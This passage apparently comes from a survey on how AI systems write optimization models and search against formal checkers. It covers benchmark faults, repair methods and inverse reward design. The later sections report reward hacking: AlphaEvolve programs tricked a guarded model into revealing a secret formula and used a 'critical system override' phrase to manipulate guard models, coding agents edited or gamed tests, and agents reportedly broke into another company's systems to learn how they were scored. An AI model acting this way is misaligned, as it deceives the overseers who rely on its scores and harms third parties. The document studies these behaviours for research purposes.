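The sum covers every plant, so a plant that is off still counts as Pᵢ of reserve. The constraint that matches the description is Σ (Pᵢuᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ R. Suppose two plants can each produce 100 megawatts, predicted demand is 90 and the required reserve is 20. The survey's version allows one plant to run alone, because it counts 10 megawatts of spare capacity at that plant and 100 at the idle one. The correct version requires both to be on. The solver reports an optimal solution for either version, with a lower cost for the wrong one.

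### Scores and faulty reference answers

Most benchmarks compare only the objective value of the solver's solution with a reference answer, so a wrong model can pass. If demand in the power example is 150 megawatts, both plants have to run anyway, and both versions of the reserve constraint lead to the same cost. Comparing the models directly is stricter but harder, because two correct models can use different extra variables or redundant constraints.

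The reference answers are often unreliable too. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts check seven benchmarks, and in six of them at least 16% of the items were faulty. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had specialists review three benchmarks four times over a month, then used the corrected versions to test OptiMind, a small language model trained to write optimization models.

| Benchmark | Faulty items in the survey's check | Items corrected or clarified for OptiMind | OptiMind's accuracy after the corrections |
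|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | at least 26% | not checked | not tested |
| IndustryOR | at least 54% | 50% | 78.5% |
| MAMO, complex problems | at least 24% | 51% | 92.3% |
| OptMATH | not checked | 41% | 91.0% |

The faults include missing data and ambiguous wording as well as wrong answers, and the two teams evidently used different criteria for what counts as a fault in MAMO. With the same model and method, correcting the items raised accuracy from 40–60% to 70–90%. Low scores on the original items are therefore weak evidence of how well language models write optimization models.

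### Optimal solutions to the wrong problem

In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 561 expert-reviewed tasks to 11 language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 91.3% correct. Of the 6,171 programs the models wrote, 1,569 crashed or ended without an optimal solution, so their failure was obvious. The solver reported an optimal solution for the other 4,602, but 338 of these (7%) had the wrong objective value. The share of wrong formulations is probably higher, because a wrong formulation that happens to reach the right value counts as correct.

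The gap can be much wider when a problem combines many rules. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that up to 91.1% of the programs for a set of retail problems produced a feasible solution, but only 0.5% were correct.

A solver can detect when a formal problem is infeasible, meaning no solution satisfies all the constraints, or unbounded, meaning the objective can improve without limit. For an infeasible problem, it can also list a small set of conflicting constraints that would become satisfiable if any one of them were removed. *ORLoopBench* tests how well language models use such lists to repair infeasible problems. Both checks examine only the formal problem, so a feasible and bounded problem passes even if it misstates the intended one. Even a problem that maximizes cost when it should minimize it, the first type of error listed in *OptArgus* (2026), will usually have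 an optimal solution.

Missing constraints are especially hard to detect this way. Removing a constraint can never make a feasible problem infeasible, and it makes the problem unbounded only if nothing else limits the objective. Something else usually limits it, as the oven did when the baker forgot the shop's limit. *ORPilot* (2026), a tool for writing optimization models, retries only after an error or an infeasible or unbounded result, so it accepts any model with an optimal solution. Retrying can also hide a mistake, because the easiest way to make an infeasible problem feasible is to delete a constraint.

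Running the program still helps. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 models revised their programs after running them, and average accuracy rose for every model, by up to 49 percentage points. Sometimes the solution itself reveals the error. In one case reported by Zhang and colleagues, the plan stored more stock than the warehouse could hold. The description gave the warehouse's capacity, so the language model was able to detect the error in the output and reverse an inequality.

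### Checks that go beyond the solver's status

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests how a model responds when the numbers in the description change. A larger budget should never lead to a worse plan. If the user must supply at least 50 loaves and the tester raises this to an impossible number, the problem should become infeasible. If the solver returns the same plan as before, the constraint is missing.

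These tests flagged none of the faithful models. A tester based on ReLoop's approach, which looks for responses below a fixed threshold, flagged 54.9% of them. These tests also caught 56.1% of the main types of formulation error and 40.4% of errors that left the objective value unchanged. They can't detect a missing constraint that would affect none of the test cases. They also need a number to change, so they can't find a rule that the description never mentions.

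Another approach compares the language model's written mathematics with its code. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to look for a decision that one allows and the other forbids. On 3,034 problems, repairing the mismatches raised the share of outputs whose mathematics and code agree from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that both agreed and had the correct answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%, so in nearly half of the final outputs the mathematics and code agreed but the answer was wrong.

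Bu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *OR for AI That Does OR*, therefore bring in outside evidence. Their system, OSCAR, needs example plans that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, with reasons. A language model writes a simulator, a program that checks whether a plan obeys the rules and calculates its value. It revises the simulator until it classifies all the examples correctly. OSCAR then generates many formal problems and keeps the one whose solution does best in the simulator.

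On five benchmark problems, OSCAR reached 95–100% accuracy with two small language models that averaged 29% and 48% on single attempts. Most of the gain seems to come from the simulator. Drawing new formal problems at random and scoring them in the same simulator could match OSCAR's accuracy, though it used 1.6 to 3.3 times the resources on the harder problems. The labelled examples can reveal a rule missing from the description only if one of them breaks it.

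### Asking the client

In a real project, much of the information is in the client's head. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 31 tasks built from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million. The agents received the original data and a short brief, and could at any time question a simulated client, who revealed business facts but gave no modelling advice. A hidden program then checked each plan against the real requirements and compared it with the solution the real client had accepted from human experts.

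The best agent, using Grok 4.6, delivered a plan that met all the requirements 88.4% of the time. It scored 0.87 on a scale where the experts' quality is 1 and an unusable plan counts as 0. For all 11 models tested, the agents' usable plans were about as good as the experts', so most of the shortfall came from plans that broke a rule. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which performed about as well as OSCAR on Bu and colleagues' five problems.

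Coding and delivery mistakes were the largest category of error for only two of the 11 models. For Grok 4.6, 69% of the identified errors concerned the objective or the treatment of uncertainty. Depending on the model, the agents also asked 87–98% of their questions before writing any solver code, which was too early to benefit from seeing a plan. Dantzig, by contrast, learned about the missing salt limit by tasting the bouillon.

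Later questions more often led to a confirmed fix. For one model, 71% of questions led to one when the agent had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, compared with 11–37% of the earliest questions across models. This doesn't prove that late questions are more useful. They tend to concern a problem the agent has already found, and an early question that prevents an error doesn't count as leading to a fix.

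### What a correction reveals

Users can also provide information by changing a plan they don't like. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, use such corrections to repair the formal problem. Their introductory example is a manufacturer that makes x motors and assembles y machines, each of which needs one motor. The formal problem leaves out this dependency:

- maximize 2x + 5y
- subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 (production) and x + y ≤ 4 (handling)
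- with x and y whole numbers of at least zero.

The solver's plan is to make three machines and no motors, for a value of 15. The user changes the plan to two of each, worth 14, which is the best plan if the number of motors (x) must be at least the number of machines (y). But the correction alone doesn't identify that rule. The table shows four repairs that all lead to the user's plan, and the plan each would produce if the production and handling limits changed.

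| Repair | Limits of 10 and 4 | Limits of 20 and 8 | Limits of 10 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many motors as machines (the real rule) | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 4 machines | 2 motors, 2 machines |
| At most two machines | 2 motors, 2 machines | 6 motors, 2 machines | 2 motors, 2 machines |
| At least two motors | 2 motors, 2 machines | 2 motors, 5 machines | 2 motors, 2 machines |
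| Each motor worth 4 instead of 2 | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 4 machines | 5 motors, no machines |

A second correction, with both limits doubled, would rule out fixed limits on machines and motors as repairs. Raising the value of a motor would still fit both corrections, and would fail only when a further correction changed the limits in a different proportion. Anyone who knows that a machine contains a motor would pick the right repair immediately. TACIT uses a language model to supply that kind of knowledge and an optimizer to check the model's suggestions against the corrections.

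### TACIT's two directions

TACIT starts with a set of past cases, each with its data, the solver's plan and the user's final plan. It searches in two directions for a formal problem under which the user's plans are optimal or nearly so and the plans the user rejected are worse.

To find a missing rule from data, an optimizer searches for a linear inequality that every user's plan satisfies and as many of the solver's current plans as possible violate. It favours inequalities with few terms because they are less likely to fit coincidences in the data. A language model then rounds the coefficients and generalizes the result. In one staff-scheduling test, the optimizer found that employees 3 and 5 never both worked on day 7. The language model extended this to the missing rule, that the two never work on the same day.

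In the top-down method, the language model proposes a change that can include new variables and unknown constants, and the optimizer finds values for the constants. In a transport test, the language model suggested that goods might travel in batches of a fixed size, and the optimizer found a batch size of 2. TACIT also readjusts the weights in the objective after either kind of change.

Adding constraints on existing variables can't fix every error, so some repairs need new variables. Suppose the true goal is to minimize dx + |x|, where x is −1, 0 or 1, but the formal objective is only dx. The right choice is 1 when d = −2, 0 when d = 0, and −1 when d = 2. Any fixed constraint on x must therefore allow both 1 and −1. But when d = 0, the formal objective is zero for every x, so the solver may return 1 or −1 instead of 0. The repair needs a new variable to represent |x|.

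### Thirty-eight simulated repairs

Bouscary and colleagues built 38 scenarios from nine kinds of problem, such as vehicle routing and facility location. Each scenario has a faulty formal problem and a hidden correct one. TACIT had five runs per scenario and received 128 cases in each run. A run succeeded if the repaired problem led to a plan within 1% of the true optimum in all 256 new cases.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol, TACIT repaired 30 of the 38 scenarios (78.9%) in at least one of the five runs. The best baseline, in which the same language model rewrote the program without the optimizer's help, repaired 23 (60.5%). The average success rate of a single run was 64.2% for TACIT and 46.8% for the baseline. TACIT took a median of about two hours per run, compared with 12 minutes for the baseline.

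The published breakdown by error type is for a weaker language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It gives the share of new cases in which the plan was within 1% of the optimum. Many scenarios combine several errors, so they count in more than one row.

| Error in the formal problem | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type of variable | 1% | 100% |
| Missing constraint on particular items, such as two named employees | 20% | 72% |
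| Constraint that wrongly excludes good plans | 17% | 68% |
| Wrong weights in the objective | 24% | 61% |
| Missing constant | 13% | 51% |
| Missing general constraint | 11% | 47% |
| Missing variable | 18% | 44% |
| Missing term in the objective | 22% | 43% |
| All scenarios | 17% | 61% |

The hardest repairs generally involve a missing part of the problem's structure. More data helped only a little. With DeepSeek, the share of successful runs rose from 36% with 32 cases to 46% with 64, then levelled off, apparently because the remaining difficulty was finding the right structure.

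All the corrections to these plans came from simulated users, and each was an optimal solution to the hidden correct problem. In one test, Bouscary and colleagues allowed corrections that were up to 5% worse than optimal but still followed every hidden rule, and DeepSeek's success rate per run fell from 45.3% to 40.5%.

The mistakes and exceptions that real users make could do more damage, because TACIT first deletes every constraint that any user's plan violates and then adds only constraints that hold for all the users' plans. A single mistaken correction could therefore make TACIT delete a valid constraint or keep it from finding the missing one.

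The results for wrongly excluded plans also depend on users being able to find a better plan than the solver's. In practice, people often accept a workable plan without knowing that the formal problem has ruled out a better one. Corrections are most informative when the solver's plan is obviously bad and the user knows how to fix it.

### Inferring an objective from decisions

Inverse optimization, an older way to learn from decisions, looks for an objective that makes the observed decisions optimal, whereas ordinary optimization looks for the best decision under a given objective. In a linear program with known constraints, a plan is optimal exactly when the objective's coefficients are a weighted sum of the active constraints' coefficients, with no negative weights.

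In the motor example, both constraints are active at (2, 2), with coefficients (2, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose a machine is worth 5 and a motor c, and the manufacturer can make fractions of each. The condition is then

(c, 5) = λ(2, 3) + μ(1, 1), with λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0.

Solving for the multipliers gives λ = 5 − c and μ = 3c − 10, so any c between 3⅓ and 5 makes the user's plan optimal. If the quantities in the plan must be whole numbers, the range widens to between 2.5 and 5. The observed plan narrows down the objective but doesn't determine it. An objective of zero would make every plan optimal, so the analyst also has to fix the scale, here by setting a machine's value at 5.

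Because this method takes the constraints as given, it attributes the effect of the missing dependency to the value of a motor. It therefore values a motor at 4, and the manufacturer ends up with five motors and no machines when the handling limit rises. Some newer methods also learn constraints, but Bouscary and colleagues point out that they don't naturally handle repairs that need new variables. Inverse optimization works best when the analyst knows the structure of the problem, the people who made the decisions chose nearly optimally, and the decisions cover varied conditions.

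### A written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the written objective as a proxy that the designer chose because it worked well in the situations they had in mind. The method assumes that the proxy leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment, and infers which true objectives are consistent with that (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018).

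The inference uses Bayes' rule. For each possible true objective r, the probability that the designer would write a particular proxy is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the value, according to r, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Multiplying this probability by the prior probability of r, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all possible objectives sum to 1, gives the updated probability of r.

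Suppose the manufacturer wrote the proxy objective 2x + 5y when it had plenty of motors in stock. Under its true objective, a machine might be worth 5 in any case, or only if there is a motor for it. When motors are plentiful, these two possible objectives agree on the value of every plan, so the manufacturer would have been equally likely to write this proxy under either. The proxy therefore provides no evidence about which is true.

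Now suppose the stock is limited. Making three machines and no motors is worth 15 under the first objective and nothing under the second, while making two machines and two motors is worth 14 under both. If the two objectives are equally likely, three machines are worth 7.5 on average, so the planner makes two of each. It would make three machines only if it assigned a probability above 93% to the first objective, under which a machine is valuable without a motor.

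This method can prevent the mistake before any user has to correct it, but only if someone has included a candidate objective in which a machine needs a motor. The planner also needs information about which conditions the designer considered, because a proxy is weak evidence about anything else. A planner that treats every unfamiliar condition as a possible danger can be too cautious to be useful. *Active Inverse Reward Design* tries to reduce the uncertainty by having the designer compare candidate objectives. Designers who forgot to mention the motors would probably recognize the right objective if they saw it.

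## AI systems searching against a formal checker

In many uses of AI, the formal problem is a program that checks attempts and returns a score, such as the area of a shape, or a verdict, such as whether software passes its tests. An AI system makes many attempts and keeps whatever does best. Unlike a learned reward model, a checker applies fixed rules that its author can read and correct. But it checks only what its author wrote, and a fast search can find what the author left out.

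### AlphaEvolve's scoring code

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model writes variations on the higher-scoring ones, and an evaluator, which the user usually supplies, runs and scores each variation. In most experiments, each program was itself a search method that had perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. One call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of scored candidates.

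According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known results for 23 of the problems and matched them for 36. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, around a central sphere of the same size so that all of them touched it. Because computer arithmetic is inexact, the total overlap between the spheres came out below 10⁻²⁰ instead of zero, but simple mathematical results can turn such a near-solution into an exact one.

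Some of the other evaluators had loopholes. In the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues wanted a function f for which the integral of f(x)f(x + t) stays as large as possible for every shift t from 0 to 1, relative to the square of the integral of f. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score. Numerical estimates can be wrong for such functions. For example, if an evaluator samples a function at 1,000 evenly spaced points, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else appears to have an integral of 1, although its true integral is 0.

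If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step length, as they did in similar problems. The integral of a step function can be computed exactly as a sum. The integral of f(x)f(x + t) is linear in t between consecutive multiples of the step length, so the evaluator can find its minimum by checking a finite number of shifts.

Another loophole came from the way an evaluator estimated values between solutions. The problem was to find the lowest possible density of triangles in a large network for every density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted as points and joined with straight lines. AlphaEvolve had to minimize the area under these lines, and the area soon fell below the proven minimum.

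The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line can pass beneath it. The lowest possible triangle density is 0 at an edge density of 1/2, and 2/9, or about 0.222, at an edge density of 2/3. The line between these points gives 0.133 at an edge density of 0.6, but the true minimum there is about 0.1415.

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the evaluator using two known facts: the minimum never falls as the edge density rises, and it rises at most three times as fast as the edge density. From each point, the new evaluator draws a flat line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, then measures the area that lies beneath all the lines. At an edge density of 0.6, the two points in the example give upper limits of 0.3 and 0.222, so the evaluator now uses 0.222 instead of 0.133. This is above the true minimum, but adding more networks brings the figure down towards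 it, and no choice of networks can bring the figure below it. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

Allowing errors in only one direction also worked for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The evaluator counted only the small cells that stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. AlphaEvolve's shape has a volume of at least 1.81 by this count, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

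Georgiev and colleagues closed other loopholes by penalizing degenerate solutions. One problem is whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Crowding vertices almost into a single point makes the distances nearly equal without helping to solve the problem. The evaluator therefore divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. In a polygon of width 1 with two neighbouring vertices a millionth apart, this multiplies the error by at least a trillion. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

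A penalty for breaking a rule must be larger than the gain from breaking it. Suppose breaking a rule raises the main score by 10 and adds a penalty of 2. If the penalty has a weight of 4, it subtracts 8, so breaking the rule still gains 2 points. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, recommends raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, stating the rule in the problem description.

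A surprising result can be correct rather than a loophole. In a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, Georgiev and colleagues expected a certain ratio to reach 0.28 for polynomials of degree 5, but AlphaEvolve's polynomials reached only 0.21. The evaluator was correct, and the researchers had forgotten that the condition on the roots ruled out the cases they had in mind. Another mathematician later proved that the lower figure was the limit.

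### Language models inside the checker

Loopholes are harder to close when the checker relies on a language model. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function. The programs could question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. After a while, the best programs worded their questions so that the model would sometimes quote the formula. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and treated any other answer as "yes". This worked better, although the cheap model often got the answers wrong.

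In another experiment, three cheap language models played guards who lied or told the truth according to different rules. A program could ask two questions before opening one of three doors, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards couldn't follow its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The version that earned $110 every time announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth. Because the checker scored the correct solution $27 below the maximum, a program could score higher by manipulating the guards.

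### Erdős problems solved as written

Sometimes the checking is sound but the problem statement is wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems the site still listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language, and a built-in verifier picked out 212 that might be correct, which mathematicians then graded.

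| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Nearly four in five of the 63 correct answers therefore solved the wrong problem. This usually happened because Aletheia lacked the site's conventions and interpreted a technical term in a different but valid way. In other cases, the website or Erdős's own writings had omitted a condition or copied it wrongly, which made the problem too easy. For eight of the 13 useful answers, the literature already contained a solution.

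Wrong statements can account for most of the solved problems even if they are rare on the list. Suppose 10% of the statements are wrong in a way that makes them easier than intended, and an AI system solves half of these but only 2% of the others. Then about 74% of the problems it solves will have wrong statements. This resembles the optimizer's curse, because the search selects the problems whose difficulty the list overstates most.

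Checking a statement against its source may not be enough to catch a flaw. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

A proof assistant doesn't solve this difficulty. Lean, the best known of these programs, checks every step of a proof written in its language. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already published a solution.

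Bloom replied that the statement correctly expressed a problem Erdős had posed in at least one place. But Erdős had posed two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from the original 1996 paper, remained open. Bloom suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly. Aristotle's proof was also very short. A short proof of a supposedly difficult problem is a good reason to reread the statement, although some problems stay open for decades only because nobody has tried them.

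Bloom later selected 68 difficult Erdős problems for a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, which has published a Lean statement of each. Epoch AI explains that proofs written in ordinary language take far too much work to check when evaluating AI systems at scale. With Lean, a computer can check any number of proofs, and people can concentrate on checking the 68 statements.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

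Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder to state incorrectly. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced the first complete computer-checked proof. They worked largely on their own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's technical account, humans sometimes suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's.

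The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, but a reader who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true doesn't have to check that those theorems mean what their names suggest. The final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If an agent had defined an elliptic curve wrongly, the proof could have failed, but the meaning of the final statement couldn't have changed.

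Two automatic checks covered most of what remained. A program called a comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The other check confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone writing in Lean can add an axiom. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, added one that makes every proposition true so that he could state a theorem without proving the results leading up to it. With that axiom, one could prove either Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation in a single line.

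Buzzard, who has led a community effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, reviewed the result and said it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. But Lean is a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem.

### The classification of finite simple groups

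The theorem van Doorn wanted to state, the classification of finite simple groups, has a more complicated statement. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to the classification, each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

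Stating this theorem in Lean requires defining every family and all 26 sporadic groups. Van Doorn's version defines most of the sporadic groups by a presentation, a list of generators and the equations they satisfy. One mistyped equation can define a different group. A participant in a Lean Zulip discussion (2024) thought that writing the definitions would be easy but that proving anything about them would be much harder.

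A completed proof rules out some of these mistakes. Suppose a typing error replaced the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with some other group. The list would then omit a finite simple group, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist.

A definition that is too broad is more dangerous because it makes the theorem easier to prove. If one family accidentally included every finite simple group, the proof would take one line. Experts therefore have to read the families' definitions closely. For the sporadic groups, they can also compare each definition with known facts, such as the number of elements in the group.

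Lean's public benchmark for AI systems similarly has people carefully review each new problem before adding it, while a comparator automatically verifies the solutions. The formal problem can still differ from the goal in other ways. For example, a user may want a proof that is short or that explains why the theorem is true, but Lean doesn't check for either quality.

### Coding agents and their tests

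Software tests usually describe the goal much less completely than a theorem's statement does. They check a program's output for some inputs, while the user wants the right output for all of them. An agent can therefore pass by storing the expected answers instead of calculating them. If it can write to the test files, it can also rewrite the constraints by changing the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software repairs, places the tests where the agent can reach them. It also points out that if an evaluation records only whether an agent completed its task, cheating raises the score.

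*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines such reward hacking as using shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. The behaviour can extend beyond test files. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently in large part to learn how it was scored.

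How often an evaluator finds test-gaming depends heavily on the tasks. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes one expected value in a task's tests or adds a check that contradicts another, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) objects that many of the cases ImpossibleBench counted involved correcting a faulty test, which a helpful programmer might also do. Agents also sometimes gamed the tests on *EvilGenie*'s solvable problems, which the paper considers more worrying because an honest solution was available.

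The benchmark's own files can be faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which measures how rewarding misbehaviour in training affects language models, found that ImpossibleBench's changes had broken the test files in 54 of 348 software-repair tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of the other. Some of these files wouldn't compile. If an agent games half of the sound tasks but can't pass any with a broken file, including the broken tasks would lower its measured gaming rate from 50% to 42% for the first type and 41% for the second. The paper excluded the broken tasks and also measured how often the models solved the original tasks.

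*SpecBench* (2026) compares a program's score on tests that the agent can use while it works with its score on tests that the agent never sees. If the program passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. A reference solution passes both sets, so the tests don't conflict. *SpecBench* treats any positive gap as gaming, but an honest agent can produce one too. Such an agent fixes the bugs that the visible tests reveal and doesn't learn about the others, so its visible score is inflated in the same way as the best of many noisy estimates. Hidden tests can also miss gaming, as *EvilGenie* found.

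### Stronger models

A stronger model is better at finding loopholes, but it is also better at solving tasks honestly and so has less need for them. The overall rate of gaming can fall even if the model has become more inclined to cheat when it can't find a solution. Here is an invented example:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks it solves honestly | 40% | 80% |
| Share of the tasks it can't solve that it games | 20% | 40% |
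| Gaming rate on solvable tasks | 12% | 8% |
| Gaming rate on impossible tasks | 20% | 40% |

The stronger model looks safer on solvable tasks and more dangerous on impossible ones. The first comparison matters more to a user with routine work, and the second to a user whose tests contain mistakes or whose tasks are too hard for the model. A single benchmark therefore can't settle whether stronger models game tests more. The answer also depends on how hard the tasks are, because even a very capable model will encounter some it can't solve.

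### Stating the intent

Stating the intent in the instructions makes the results easier to interpret. Under ImpossibleBench's strictest prompt, the model must report tests that contradict the specification and must not modify them. A model that edits a test anyway breaks an explicit rule, even if its correction is sensible.

Instructions don't always stop agents from changing tests. *EvilGenie* found that agents changed tests much less often on its ambiguous problems than in ImpossibleBench, although only ImpossibleBench's agents were explicitly told not to. The tasks also differed, so the instructions didn't necessarily make agents change tests more often. An agent can't pass ImpossibleBench's tests honestly, but it may still find an honest solution to an ambiguous problem.

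AlphaEvolve provides a clearer example of how an instruction can have little effect when the score measures something else. Georgiev and colleagues asked it to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one cell uncovered in each row and column. They told it to find a method for every n, but scored its programs only on perfect squares. It reached the optimum for all perfect squares (2,112 rectangles when n is 2,025), but its results for other values of n were inconsistent.

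In a search like AlphaEvolve's, the instructions influence what the language model proposes, but the score determines which proposals survive. Suppose an instruction lowers the share of proposals that exploit a loophole from 10% to 0.1%. For a coding agent that makes one attempt, the risk falls by a factor of 100. A search that generates 5,000 independent proposals still has a 99% chance of including at least one that exploits the loophole, and if that proposal gets the highest score, the search will keep it and build on it. If the tests are stored where the agent can't write to them, it can't edit them however many attempts it makes, but a program can still return memorized answers.
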